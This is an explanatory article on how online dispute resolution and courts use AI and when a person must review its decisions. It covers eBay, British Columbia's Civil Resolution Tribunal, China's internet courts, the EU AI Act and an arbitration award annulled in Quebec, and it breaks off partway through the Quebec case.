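# Human review of AI decisions in online dispute resolution and the courts

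## How online dispute resolution uses AI, and when a decision becomes final

Online dispute resolution (ODR) is the settlement of disputes mainly through software. Companies run some ODR services, such as the complaint systems inside online marketplaces, and governments run others as public tribunals. ODR grew out of alternative dispute resolution (ADR), the settlement of disputes outside court by negotiation, mediation, arbitration or an ombudsman-type body. In an early test in March 1999, the auction site eBay linked to a service run by Ethan Katsh, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Katsh recalls in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR* that the service received about 200 disputes in two weeks, more than anyone had handled online before.

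Some online dispute resolution software only sorts complaints and carries messages. Other software, increasingly using artificial intelligence (AI), predicts how a case would end, proposes settlements or drafts decisions. In a few private schemes, the output takes effect with no person involved. Courts, legislators and arbitral institutions disagree about who may make the final decision, and about whether a person must review the case before that decision binds anyone or only if a party complains afterwards.

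### Who decides, and whether the result binds

In negotiation, the two sides talk to each other and settle on whatever terms both accept. Neither has to settle, but if they reach an agreement, it binds them as a contract. Mediation adds a neutral person who helps them talk but cannot impose terms. In arbitration, the parties agree, often in a contract signed long before the dispute, to let a private decision-maker rule on it. That ruling, called the award, binds them, and courts will enforce it. Adjudication, in its narrower sense, is a decision by a judge or tribunal member whose authority comes from the state, so the defendant does not have to consent.

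In practice, people use these terms more loosely. *(A)I rest my case* (Duncan, Leroni and Mahomed, 2026), an overview by three lawyers at the firm Webber Wentzel, counts non-binding rulings as online arbitration too. An ADR entity, a body approved under EU law to handle disputes between consumers and traders, may propose a solution or impose one, depending on its rules. A procedure's name is therefore a poor guide to whether its result is binding, and finding out requires reading the rules.

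### A 400-euro claim at five degrees of AI involvement

Suppose a consumer buys a washing machine from an online trader for 400 euros, and the drum seizes after eight months. She wants her money back, but the trader says she overloaded it. EU sales law presumes that a defect that appears within a year was there at delivery unless the trader proves otherwise, so the outcome depends largely on the trader's evidence.

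She takes the claim to an ADR entity. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025), which amends the EU's rules on consumer ADR, the procedure should be free or carry a nominal fee. The trader normally has 20 working days to say whether it will take part, and 30 at most. If it doesn't reply, the entity may treat that as a refusal and close the case. The handling of this claim could involve AI in any of five ways.

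The mildest use of AI is guidance, which the buyer is free to ignore. A system asks when she bought the machine and what went wrong, tells her about the legal guarantee, and offers a template for a letter to the trader.

A system could also predict the outcome by comparing her facts with past cases and estimating, say, a 70 per cent chance of a full refund. The estimate binds nobody either, but it changes what both sides will settle for, and if the person handling the case sees the figure, it may influence their view before the trader has answered. Duncan and colleagues class outcome prediction as a higher-risk use of AI, along with scoring the parties' credibility and generating automated decisions. They regard translation, triage and summaries for a mediator as largely uncontroversial.

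In a settlement proposal, the system suggests an amount that either side can reject. An older variant, automated negotiation, works without assessing the merits of the case. Each side confidentially enters the amount it would accept or pay, and an algorithm checks whether the two overlap. If the consumer would take 250 euros and the trader would pay 300, a rule that splits the difference produces 275. This result is still a proposal if the parties can reject it, but it ends the dispute, within the limits they both chose, if they agreed beforehand that any overlap would settle the case.

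The fourth possibility is a draft decision. The system reads the file and writes a reasoned ruling that orders the trader to refund 400 euros. A person then reads the draft and either signs it, with any changes, or rejects it. The AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) works this way. The Action Committee, which helps Canada's courts to modernise, describes a more limited use in its *Repository of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiatives in Canadian Courts and Tribunals*, current to February 2026. The chatbots that the Superior Court of Québec began to pilot in autumn 2025 support judges in research, drafting and translation but refuse any request to produce a decision.

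The automatic decision comes last. The system finds for the consumer and instructs the payment provider to return the 400 euros without anyone signing anything.

One way to distinguish advice from a decision is to ask what happens if nobody does anything further. The 400 euros stay where they are after guidance, a prediction, an open proposal or an unsigned draft, but are transferred after an automatic decision. By this test, a system that produces any of the first four is an "AI adviser", and one that makes automatic decisions is an "AI decision-maker".

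One weakness of the test is that it depends only on form, so a reviewer who signs forty drafts an hour passes it as easily as one who reads the whole file. Perhaps for that reason, EU legislators chose a broader scope. In the recitals of the European Union's directive, the "decision-making process" includes every action that influences the outcome of a dispute or the choice whether to deal with it, but excludes purely administrative or technical tasks. If an ADR entity uses automated means anywhere in that process, the parties should be told in advance and should be able to ask a natural person to review the outcome. This probably covers both a prediction on the case handler's screen and software that rejects the washing-machine claim at intake, before anyone has considered the drum.

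### eBay's dispute process

Automatic decisions are older than the current interest in AI. eBay brought dispute resolution in-house in 2003 and hired Colin Rule to build it. About 1 per cent of purchases on the site led to a dispute, which meant more than 60 million disputes a year, with an average value of about 100 dollars. Rule (2017) points out in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* that even 1,000 skilled mediators could not have kept up, because each would have faced 60,000 cases a year.

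A buyer with faulty or missing goods first picked the problem from a set of detailed forms, and the software composed the first message to the seller from those choices. Buyers got no free text box at this stage because eBay had found from its data that a hostile first message usually set the tone for the rest of the exchange. The seller, who had the money and a reputation to protect, wrote the first open message. The two then negotiated directly on the same platform. If that failed, either side could escalate the case without the other's agreement, and eBay and its payment provider, PayPal, decided it. Rule and his colleagues had considered leaving the outcome to the parties but rejected the idea, because a seller who already holds the money has a strong reason to stall.

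eBay went further with disputes over unpaid items, designing that process to run on technology alone. The seller reported that a buyer had not paid. The buyer had seven days to answer that they had already paid, would pay now or did not want to pay. The seller could close the exchange at any point and give the buyer a "strike", and too many strikes in too short a time led to automatic suspension of the account. Buyers could appeal against a strike, but they did not know that the software granted every first appeal. Staff reviewed only second appeals. Because 98 per cent of appeals concerned a first strike, staff handled only a few thousand of the millions of cases each year.

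This is an early but unusual case of review on request. eBay could keep the process inexpensive by being generous, since forgiving a first strike did it little harm. In the washing-machine case, granting every first appeal would mean taking 400 euros from one party and giving them to the other.

The best-known figure about the system is that 90 per cent of disputes were "resolved entirely by software". It comes from *Using Technology to Manage High Volume Caseloads* (Rule, 2010), slides from Rule's time as a director at eBay and PayPal, so it is the company's own number and is now sixteen years old. The same slide adds that most cases ended amicably, so buyers and sellers settled most of the 60 million disputes a year between themselves, prompted by the platform, rather than receiving a ruling from software. The remaining tenth still came to some six million cases a year that needed staff.

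eBay later confirmed that software alone decided some disputes. In ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015), an article on a trade news site, the company explained that algorithms handled cases that met specific criteria and followed the same decision-making process as a customer service agent would. ChannelX's own examples of suitable cases are missing payments, items never recorded as sent and parcels without tracking. In each of these a record either exists or does not. The washing machine is a harder case, because somebody has to judge why the drum seized.

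### British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which opened in 2016 as Canada's first online tribunal, also filters disputes in stages, but the last stage always involves a person. It hears small claims up to 5,000 Canadian dollars, condominium disputes of any size, and cases about vehicle accidents, societies, cooperatives and intimate images shared without consent.

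A buyer with a broken washing machine would begin with the Solution Explorer, a free and anonymous questionnaire in which each answer determines the next question. At the end, it provides legal information that fits the answers, letter templates and the right claim form. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025), people used it 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and 25 per cent of those uses led to a claim. The tribunal takes this as a sign that many people solved their problem on their own. Some surely did, but the figure is equally consistent with people giving up.

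If the buyer files a claim and the seller responds, the two can negotiate on the tribunal's platform. If that fails, a case manager tries to help them reach an agreement, which a tribunal member can turn into an enforceable order. If they still do not agree, a member decides the claim, usually on written evidence and arguments and sometimes after a video hearing. Intimate image claims skip the negotiation and go to a member quickly.

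The tribunal closed 6,928 disputes that year. In 54 per cent of them, the applicant withdrew the claim or the parties reached an agreement, and 23 per cent ended with a member's final decision. Another 16 per cent ended by default or non-compliance, mostly because the respondent never answered. When that happens, the member generally assumes that the respondent is liable. In small claims, default and non-compliance decisions (1,044) were almost as common as final decisions on the merits (1,081). So even a tribunal where only people decide can issue many decisions that require little human judgment.

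The Civil Resolution Tribunal is also slow. The average dispute took 277 days, up from 150 days two years earlier, and the tribunal blames rising volumes and a shortage of staff and members. In a monthly count from 2026, it took in 906 new disputes across all categories and closed 848, leaving 9,874 open, compared with 8,044 in March 2025.

The tribunal has decided against almost every use of AI. The Action Committee reports that its AI sub-committee judges current systems too unreliable for legal work. In demonstrations, tribunal representatives had seen generative AI, the kind that writes text, give wrong answers although its source material was entirely correct. Staff would therefore have to check all its output, and the tribunal concluded that this work would outweigh the savings from AI drafting. It also saw a risk to its reputation, since its members had criticised and penalised parties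 for careless use of the same tools. The tribunal uses AI only in the Solution Explorer, where a basic, non-generative kind helps move users through the questions. This AI does not influence the information users receive, all of which staff wrote by hand. Employees may also try the AI features in ordinary office software for administrative tasks, with a supervisor's approval.

Demonstrations are weak evidence, and the repository gives no error rates, but the argument about workload does not depend on a particular rate. Review before finality is worthwhile only if checking a draft takes clearly less work than writing the decision, so a tribunal that typically handles small claims with short files has less to gain than one with long files. The Civil Resolution Tribunal is similarly cautious about parties' use of AI. Its rules, explained in *Can I use AI tools in evidence and arguments?*, prohibit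 parties from citing invented cases or submitting evidence that an AI tool has created or altered, and a tribunal member may order a party who does so to pay the other side's expenses.

### When a decision becomes final

A decision is final here when it binds the parties and they can undo it only by appeal or on narrow legal grounds. Procedures reach that point at very different stages.

A settlement proposal becomes final only if both sides accept it. A court judgment is binding, but the losing party can usually appeal to a higher court, which can correct mistakes of law and sometimes of fact. Many countries restrict appeals over small sums.

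Decisions of the Civil Resolution Tribunal are harder to overturn. A dissatisfied party can ask the Supreme Court of British Columbia for judicial review, but the tribunal's *What is a judicial review?* explains that a judge generally overturns a decision only for serious errors or unfairness. How serious the problem must be depends on the type of claim. For condominium disputes, the court has applied the standard of "patent unreasonableness", which requires an immediately obvious defect, according to the Law Students' Legal Advice Program's *Small Claims Appeals*. Respondents who lost by default have an easier option, which is to ask the tribunal itself to cancel the decision. It approved 73 of the 83 such requests it ruled on in 2024/25, generally because the respondent had never received the notice of the dispute.

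An arbitral award is even harder to undo. Many countries have based their arbitration statutes on a model law from the United Nations commission on trade law, which lets a court set aside, or annul, an award only on a few grounds. A court may do so if the arbitration agreement was invalid or a party lacked the capacity to make it, if a party had no proper notice or could not present its case, if the arbitrator ruled on something outside the agreement, or if the appointment or procedure departed from what the parties had agreed. It may also do so if the law does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute or if the award conflicts with public policy. A mistake about the law is not a ground. England allows appeals on a point of law, but parties can exclude them in advance. The grounds are deliberately narrow because people who choose arbitration usually want it to end the dispute.

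Whether an AI error can be corrected depends on the procedure. In this example, the buyer of the washing machine is a café owner, because EU law rarely lets a trader hold a consumer to an arbitration clause signed before the dispute. The drum seized in the eighth month, and the system rejects her claim because it misreads the contract's two-year warranty as six months. If this is only a proposal, she can refuse it and point to the clause. If a judge has adopted the mistake, an appeal court can correct it. If an arbitrator has adopted it in an award, a court that hears the challenge will leave the mistake in place, because the café owner had notice, made her arguments and got a ruling on the question she had submitted. In arbitration, a person therefore has to catch the error before the award, since hardly anyone has the power to correct it afterwards.

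For small claims, court and arbitration differ less in practice than the law suggests. Rule found it hard to imagine a disputant who would pay 30 dollars to resolve a 50-dollar dispute, and the same reasoning applies to appeals. Few people would spend more than 400 euros to appeal a 400-euro claim, so the first human review of such a case may well be the last in court too. The law still offers a remedy in court to anyone willing to pay for it, but mostly doesn't in arbitration.

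The positions of courts, legislators and institutions on AI can be grouped by who makes the final decision and when a person examines the case.

| View | What AI may do | Who makes the final decision | When a person examines the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a judge may decide in court | Inform and assist | A judge | Before judgment |
| An arbitrator may not delegate | Assist, without taking over any of the arbitrator's judgment | The arbitrator | Before the award |
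| AI may draft if a person signs | Write the proposed decision | The person who signs | Before finality, in every case |
| AI may decide subject to review on request | Produce the outcome | The AI system, or a reviewer if a party asks | After the outcome, only on request |
| AI may decide finally by agreement | Produce a binding decision | The AI system | Only if the parties' agreement provides for it |

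## Virtual agents in courts and the view that only a judge may decide

Many lawyers and legislators hold that AI may inform and assist a court, but that only a judge may decide. Virtual agents are chatbots and avatars that deal with court users or announce decisions in a court's name. This work is much more limited than deciding cases, but several of the news reports suggesting that a court had already let AI decide were about virtual agents.

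### Avatars and chatbots

Two avatars called Daniel and Victoria present the news of every ruling by the Arizona Supreme Court. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025), they were believed to be the first human-like AI characters created by a US state court system to address the public. In October 2024, the court began issuing press releases that summarise and explain its rulings. According to The Copper Courier, the avatars deliver those releases in videos made with a program called Creatify. The court first considered producing ordinary short videos, but said in a statement reproduced in FOX 10 Phoenix's *AI reporters unveiled for Arizona Supreme Court* that avatars achieved similar results in much less time.

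The Arizona Supreme Court's two AI avatars explain rulings on video but don't affect them, since the justices have decided the case before either avatar appears. In the Washington Examiner's *Arizona Supreme Court to use AI news reporters to explain rulings*, Chief Justice Ann Timmer describes the court issuing its decision and then helping people understand it.

The avatars can still do harm. Some viewers reacted badly to the use of Daniel in a capital case, as the Phoenix New Times headline *Arizona court explained death penalty ruling with 'dystopian' AI video* suggests. A summary can also mislead people about a sound ruling, for instance if a tenant relies on a short video that leaves out the exception covering her lease.

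Chatbots that answer procedural questions carry a more practical risk. Fortune mentions a Florida court whose animated chatbot helps visitors navigate its website. If such a chatbot gave a defendant the wrong deadline, she could lose by default before a judge had read anything she wrote.

Telephone systems have the same weakness. *Hangzhou Internet Court unveils AI voice assistant* (2019), an article on the Chinese city's website, describes software that calls parties to notify them and confirm information. It could identify 85 per cent of what callers intended, presumably leaving staff to sort out the rest. Reliable notice matters because a missed notice was the usual reason British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal cancelled its own default decisions.

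### The virtual judges of China's internet courts

China set up its first internet court in Hangzhou in 2017, for disputes with a digital aspect such as online sales and copyright, and added others in Beijing and Guangzhou. The Hangzhou and Beijing courts have both shown the press an "AI judge".

In June 2019, Xinhua's *Beijing Internet court launches AI judge* (2019) announced an AI judge "claimed to be 'the first of its kind in the world'". The article describes a female figure whose voice, facial expressions and movements were modelled on a real person, and whose tasks were to receive litigants and guide them through the online platform. The Beijing Internet Court's *White Paper on the Application of Internet Technology in Judicial Practice* (2019), published two months later, explains that a user picks or types a question and the "AI virtual judge" answers by voice and text. Despite its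 name, it worked as a small help desk, able to answer 82 questions in four categories.

The same court had another tool that came much closer to judging than the virtual agent did, generating five types of judgment document with one click from the key elements of a case. How closely a judge reads such a draft matters far more to the losing party than whether the help desk uses a virtual agent. By August 2019, the court's software had produced 343,645 documents. Of these, 266,148 were fixed-format papers such as summonses, and 73,298 were claims and other documents for litigants. The remaining 4,199, or about 1 per cent, were judgments, decrees and mediation documents.

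Hangzhou's avatar appeared at a pretrial meeting when officials demonstrated the court to journalists. The black-robed figure, seated under the national emblem, asked whether the defendant objected to the other side's blockchain evidence. In the AFP report, published in Courthouse News' *Chinese Digital Courts*, officials explain that human judges monitor the proceedings and make the major rulings, although the report opens with "artificial-intelligence judges". The report also gives a figure of more than 3 million cases or other procedures handled through a "mobile court" on the messaging platform WeChat, where people can file claims, exchange evidence and attend hearings. This figure is not a count of decisions by software.

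China's highest court has since put the limit in writing. Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a nationwide policy that took effect on 8 December 2022, bars AI from deciding in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. Judges may use AI's results only for reference, and the person who makes the decision remains responsible for it.

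### The Estonian "robot judge"

The best-known AI judge, Estonia's "robot judge", never existed. In March 2019, Wired reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design one for small claims. Other outlets repeated the story, including the World Economic Forum in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation's justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* reported that the system would analyse the documents in claims below 7,000 euros and reach a decision, which the parties could appeal to a human judge.

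Almost three years after the Wired article, the Estonian Ministry of Justice published *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), which calls the article misleading and says the Estonian public sector had never had a project to develop an AI judge "or even an ambition" to do so. The ministry had two machine-learning projects under way at the time, one to transcribe hearings and one to anonymise judgments.

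The ministry did have a plan that somewhat resembled the story. It wanted to automate the order-for-payment procedure, a simple way to collect uncontested debts. One department of one courthouse handles the procedure for the whole country. Court officials run it with software that tracks deadlines and generates and sends all the documents, none of which needs a signature. Staff still check some things by hand, such as debtors' addresses. The ministry thought the procedure could become autonomous in future, and it was looking at automating procedural decisions elsewhere "where possible". The correction therefore rules out replacing judges with machines, but still allows machines to do the work of court officials.

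Many of the courts' difficulties were more ordinary. In its yearbook, the Supreme Court of Estonia recalls its chief justice's complaint that judges still signed decisions on paper because signing them digitally took too long. The court suggests that adapting the legal framework and building a suitable technical solution would probably be enough to fix that.

### Why a judge

The argument for a human judge concerns who may exercise the state's power over a citizen and on what terms. Researchers have begun to compare the accuracy of models with that of judges, but the argument would still have force if a model made fewer mistakes.

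Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a fair and public hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. For a judge, independence means that a minister who dislikes a ruling cannot dismiss her or cut her salary. Software has no such protection. A ministry or its contractor may well buy, configure and update it, and a change in the settings could bias the outcomes of thousands of cases without anyone pressuring a single judge. A court could meet part of this objection by controlling its own software and publishing the rules it follows, though few courts have the staff to inspect a large language model that an outside company trained.

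Requiring a human signature doesn't guarantee independence either. Article 10 of the Supreme People's Court's Opinions supports software that warns of rulings that deviate from the norm. Zheng Ge, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, writes in Beijing Review that such systems send reminders to the presiding judge and to superiors if a draft departs seriously from earlier cases. The aim is reasonable, since two tenants with the same facts ought to get the same result. But a judge who knows her superiors will be alerted has a motive to stay close to the average, whatever she thinks of the case. The pressure may be considerable at the Beijing Internet Court, which describes four levels of approval for judgments, from the judge up to the trial committee. A court can therefore comply with Article 5 in every case and still lose some of the independence that makes human judges valuable.

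Accountability requires an authority that cannot pass on the blame, but it does not on its own require a person in every case. A judge normally gives judgment in public and under her own name, and a party can appeal or complain about her conduct. When two US federal judges withdrew orders in 2025 because AI-assisted drafts had put errors into them, it was clear who was responsible. With an automatic decision, the court and its software supplier can blame each other. The law could prevent this by making the court answer for its software, much as a tax office answers for the bills its computers send out.

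Judges must also give reasons, so that the losing party can see whether anyone considered her argument and an appeal court can check the decision. *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law* lists the difficulty of giving reasons for decisions made by opaque machine-learning systems among the problems that the EU's AI law does not directly address. This difficulty was a very strong objection to software that produced only a score, but it is a weaker objection to a language model, which can write pages of reasons for any result. Those reasons may not describe how the model reached the result, but judges, too, sometimes reach a conclusion first and find the arguments afterwards. An appeal court examines a judge's written reasons and cannot see her thinking, so it could examine a model's reasons in much the same way.

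The arguments from discretion and from the development of the law are harder to answer. Legislators use words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" because they cannot foresee every case, and they expect somebody to decide how those words apply. Higher courts also sometimes change an old rule that no longer fits. A system built on past judgments can estimate what past judges would have done, and it might even suggest that they were wrong, but no one has given it the authority to change the law. Routine cases matter here too, because a new question reaches the higher courts only if a person at a lower level noticed that it was new.

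### An undisputed debt of 180 euros

These arguments look different in a very small case. Suppose a phone company claims 180 euros in unpaid bills from a former customer. In a typical order-for-payment procedure, the company fills in a form and the court orders the customer to pay or object by a deadline. If she objects, the dispute moves to ordinary proceedings. If she does nothing, the company can enforce the order.

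The decision involves almost no discretion, and nobody expects the case to develop the law. The only reasons to give are that the company claimed this sum and the customer did not object. Independence still matters, because the state may seize the customer's wages to enforce the order, and companies that file thousands of claims a year should have no say over the software that grants them. Some authority must also answer for mistakes. A court could meet both requirements without a judge reading the form, and in Estonia court officials already handle the procedure.

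The practical reason for leaving judges out is the number of cases. According to court statistics cited by the law firm NJORD Law, Estonia's county courts had 45,566 payment-order cases and 33,658 other civil matters in 2020. The county courts had 152 judges in early 2021, so deciding the payment orders too would give each judge about 300 more cases a year. Debt cases were also an early use of court AI in China. According to the Inquirer's *Chinese AI Helps Make Legal Decisions* (2023), Xiao Zhi, an AI assistant to a judge in Hangzhou, first helped in a trial of ten people who had failed to repay bank loans.

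The weak point is the word "undisputed", because a court knows only that the customer has not answered. She may agree that she owes the money, but she may also have moved house or been too frightened to open the envelope. Her contract could also contain a term that no court would enforce. In *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), a Spanish case about a car loan with default interest of 29 per cent, the EU's Court of Justice held that a court must be able to examine such a term for unfairness at this stage, even if the consumer has not objected. Software can flag an interest rate above a set threshold, but whether a term is unfair depends on the rest of the contract and the circumstances in which the consumer signed it.

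A judge therefore adds little to most of these cases, but a great deal when the customer objects or the contract looks suspicious. A procedure that issued the orders automatically would need a reliable check that the customer received the notice, a way to pick out doubtful terms, and an easy route to a judge. With these safeguards, the case for letting only a judge decide would be much weaker for such debts, but just as strong for the washing machine dispute, where somebody has to weigh the evidence on why the drum seized.

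### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) classifies certain uses of AI as "high-risk", which subjects them to legal duties but does not ban them. Point 8(a) of Annex III covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law and apply the law to concrete facts. It also covers systems "used in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution, and it makes no exception for small debts.

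A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome. Systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, or improve work that a person has already finished, can qualify. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives people who must apply the Act examples of which systems the Commission considers high-risk and which it considers exempt.

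| Task | Outside the class, or exempt | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | Searching case law by keyword or area of law | Selecting law and precedents by analysing the facts of the case |
| Intake | Sorting new claims by type | Recommending whether a claim is admissible |
| Repetitive cases | Extracting facts and grouping similar claims | Suggesting text for the decision, based on earlier outcomes |
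| Judgments | Improving the style of a judgment that a judge has drafted | Drafting the reasoning or the decision |
| Small claims and undisputed debts | Checking that a party has paid the court fee | Drafting the decision or the order for payment |

The Commission places website chatbots and plain-language summaries of judgments outside the high-risk class, so systems like Arizona's avatars would not fall under the high-risk duties in Europe. A tool that drafts undisputed payment orders is high-risk, even if it relies on structured data and templates, because the Commission considers it too close to the decision to be exempt. According to Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, the Commission allows no loophole for a "human in the loop", so a court cannot avoid the duties by having a person check the output.

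According to Aceris Law, the duties include risk management, data controls, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 14, which covers human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

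Article 14 does not require anyone to examine every output. For remote biometric identification, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the legislators wrote no comparable rule for courts. The clearest statement that a person must decide is in the preamble, where the European Union's *Recital 61* (2024) states that AI may support judges but not replace them, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

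A recital guides the interpretation of a law but does not bind anyone by itself. So a court that let software issue payment orders, with trained staff able to stop the software or reverse its orders, could arguably satisfy Article 14 while disregarding recital 61. Annex III doesn't settle the matter, since it covers systems that "assist" a judicial authority, presumably because the drafters assumed the authority would be a person. A debtor challenging such an order would probably do better to invoke her right to an independent tribunal, or national rules on who may give judgment.

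For disputes outside court, recital 61 also requires that the outcome have legal effects for the parties. An ADR entity that can impose a refund of 400 euros would meet this condition. One that only proposes a refund probably wouldn't, although this is arguable because a proposal that both sides accept becomes a contract. Even if an entity doesn't meet the condition, its use of AI may fall under the EU's directive on consumer ADR, which has broader provisions on notice and human review.

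Arbitration seems to be covered, because an award binds the parties. Appleton's *EU AI Act High Risk Guidelines Consultation Letter* (2026) supports the Commission's draft guidelines on this point. Ciarb's *We have signed a letter to the EU Commission about AI* (2026) reports that sixteen arbitral institutions have asked the Commission to limit the duties to AI that tribunals use for decision-making and adjudication. Ciarb, one of the signatories, expects the final guidelines at the end of 2026. They will not settle the matter for good, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

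None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national supervisory structures were late. A court that puts a drafting tool into service before then, for example in November 2027, and does not significantly change its design has until 2 August 2030 to comply. The 2030 deadline applies only to systems intended for public authorities, so a private ADR provider with an unchanged system from before December 2027 could apparently stay outside the duties indefinitely, though few providers will keep their software unchanged for that long.

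### Guidance for courts outside the EU

The AI Act is law, although its central sentence on judges is in a recital, whereas the Chinese Opinions are judicial policy issued by the Supreme People's Court. The University of Oxford's *China AI Justice Atlas* describes them as the principal guidance on AI in China's courts as of August 2025. Chinese judges have good reason to follow a policy from the country's highest court, but a litigant who suspects that software decided her case would find it harder to rely on that policy than on a statute.

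The Opinions also encourage courts to use AI for reviewing evidence, finding similar cases and drafting legal documents, and they set a goal of high-level AI support throughout the judicial process by 2030. Users may decline the assistance or stop using it at any time, but that freedom is probably worth less to a judge whose superiors receive alerts about unusual drafts.

The University of Oxford reports that in 2025 the Xiamen Maritime Court in China issued a ruling requiring lawyers in civil proceedings to fully disclose their use of AI. The court then published guidelines, on a trial basis, for AI use by participants in litigation. Disclosure by lawyers helps judges know which documents to check more carefully, but the parties learn nothing from it about the judge's own use of AI.

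UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, has written guidelines on the use of AI in courts and tribunals worldwide. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* presents them as practical guidance for judges and judicial institutions, so they bind no court unless a country adopts them as rules. According to OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*, they contain 15 principles, including transparency, auditability and human oversight, and are meant to ensure that AI supports human judgment without replacing it. OlarteMoure also cites figures that suggest practice is far from that aim. Of the judicial staff surveyed, 44 per cent already used AI tools but only 9 per cent had received any training, so about four in five users or more had none.

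## The view that an arbitrator may not delegate any part of a decision

Because an arbitrator's power comes mainly from the parties' agreement, many arbitration lawyers conclude that an arbitrator may use AI but may not delegate any part of the decision to it. Delegation here means passing on judgment that the law or the parties entrusted to one person. In the leading case, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), a Quebec Superior Court judge annulled an award after finding that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI.

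### The argument from appointment

Parties may choose an arbitrator because he knows their industry, runs hearings well or is available soon. Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer, says the Quebec ruling rests on the premise that parties who select an arbitrator to hear their dispute are entitled to expect that arbitrator to decide it.

The judge also relied on an old maxim, "he who decides must hear". Suppose the café owner with the broken washing machine explains at a hearing why her contract's warranty runs for two years. If the arbitrator listens but then lets an AI system decide from his summary, she has made her case to someone who doesn't decide it. A system with the full transcript would have her own words, but it still wouldn't be the arbitrator she and the trader appointed.

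This argument is stronger when the parties had more choice over who would decide their dispute. Two shipping companies that spend a month agreeing on a retired judge have a strong claim to that judge's own decision. A customer who clicked "accept" on standard terms didn't choose a particular arbitrator, although she could still reasonably assume that "arbitrator" meant a person.

If the parties' agreement is the reason an arbitrator may not delegate, the parties can also agree to allow it. Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, a commentary on the ruling, accepts this and concludes that parties may entrust some or even all of the decision to AI. Anyone who wants to prohibit that needs a different argument, such as that the public would lose confidence in arbitration.

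### Research, drafting and judgment

In the café owner's case, the arbitrator has to decide whether the warranty lasts two years, as the contract provides, or six months, as the trader claims. He could ask an AI system for cases on conflicting warranty terms. If he reads those cases and looks for others, he has had help with research. But if he relies on the system's account of them, the system has largely settled which law applies, because it has selected the precedents and stated what they mean. Checking the citations would expose invented cases, but not real ones that the system left out.

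Whether an arbitrator can delegate drafting depends largely on what he has worked out beforehand. If he has decided that the two-year clause prevails, written down why, and asked the system to turn his notes into clear prose, the reasoning is still his. But if he only tells the system to write an award rejecting the claim, he has picked the winner and left the system to supply the grounds. The Quebec Superior Court cites an earlier appeal ruling for the point that people who decide cases often discover their first impression was wrong when they try to write down reasons for it. An arbitrator who leaves the writing to a language model may never discover such a mistake.

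Judgment covers the choices that determine the outcome, such as which witness to believe, what a clause means and how much to award, as well as procedural choices such as whether to admit a late document. Supporters of this view agree that an arbitrator may not hand any of these over without the parties' consent. The difficult case is an arbitrator who, before he has formed a view, asks the system who should win and finds its answer persuasive. He may sincerely believe that he decided the case himself, and no one could tell otherwise from the award.

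Whether an arbitrator may delegate a task therefore depends little on what the task is called. A more useful test is whether the arbitrator did enough of his own work to notice if the system was wrong. Courts can rarely apply this test directly because they see the award but not the work behind it. In Quebec, however, the award itself showed that the arbitrator had not done enough.

### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

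Centre de Santé Osman provides housing for adults under contract to a Montreal health authority, now part of the public body Santé Québec. It signed two agreements in August 2019 and, according to its association, went 23 months without pay before the first resident arrived. It sought about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for that period, during which it had declared several places available.

The authority refused in August 2021 and confirmed its refusal that November. A national agreement between the health ministry and ARIHQ, the association that represents such homes, required written notice of a dispute within 90 days. ARIHQ sent its notice on 1 August 2024, almost three years later. The case then went to an arbitrator, whom the parties had to choose from a list of ten.

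After a half-day hearing in July 2025, the arbitrator dismissed the claim on 8 August because the notice was late. He reasoned that organisations negotiating as equals may agree on strict deadlines, and he cited five authorities for this, none of which existed. One was an article in a bar association publication, which nobody could trace. Three were court decisions whose reference numbers belonged to unrelated cases. The fifth was an arbitral award that supposedly upheld a 30-day deadline in a contract, but the real decision with that number came from a labour tribunal and concerned a 30-day deadline in the Labour Code. The arbitrator cited nothing else in his own analysis, and the genuine cases in the award appeared only in his summary of the parties' arguments.

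ARIHQ and Osman asked the Superior Court to annul the award on two grounds. They had also argued that the arbitrator infringed their right to be heard, but withdrew that argument at the hearing.

Their first ground was public order. Quebec's Civil Code prohibits parties from changing the legal time limit for bringing a claim, which was three years here, and they argued that the 90-day deadline changed that limit. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument on 22 April 2026. In Quebec too, a mistake of law isn't enough to annul an award, even if it concerns a rule that parties cannot contract out of, unless the result is incompatible with fundamental principles of public order. Sheehan found no such conflict, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract. The arbitrator's conclusion was therefore defensible, although the award cited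 no real authority for it.

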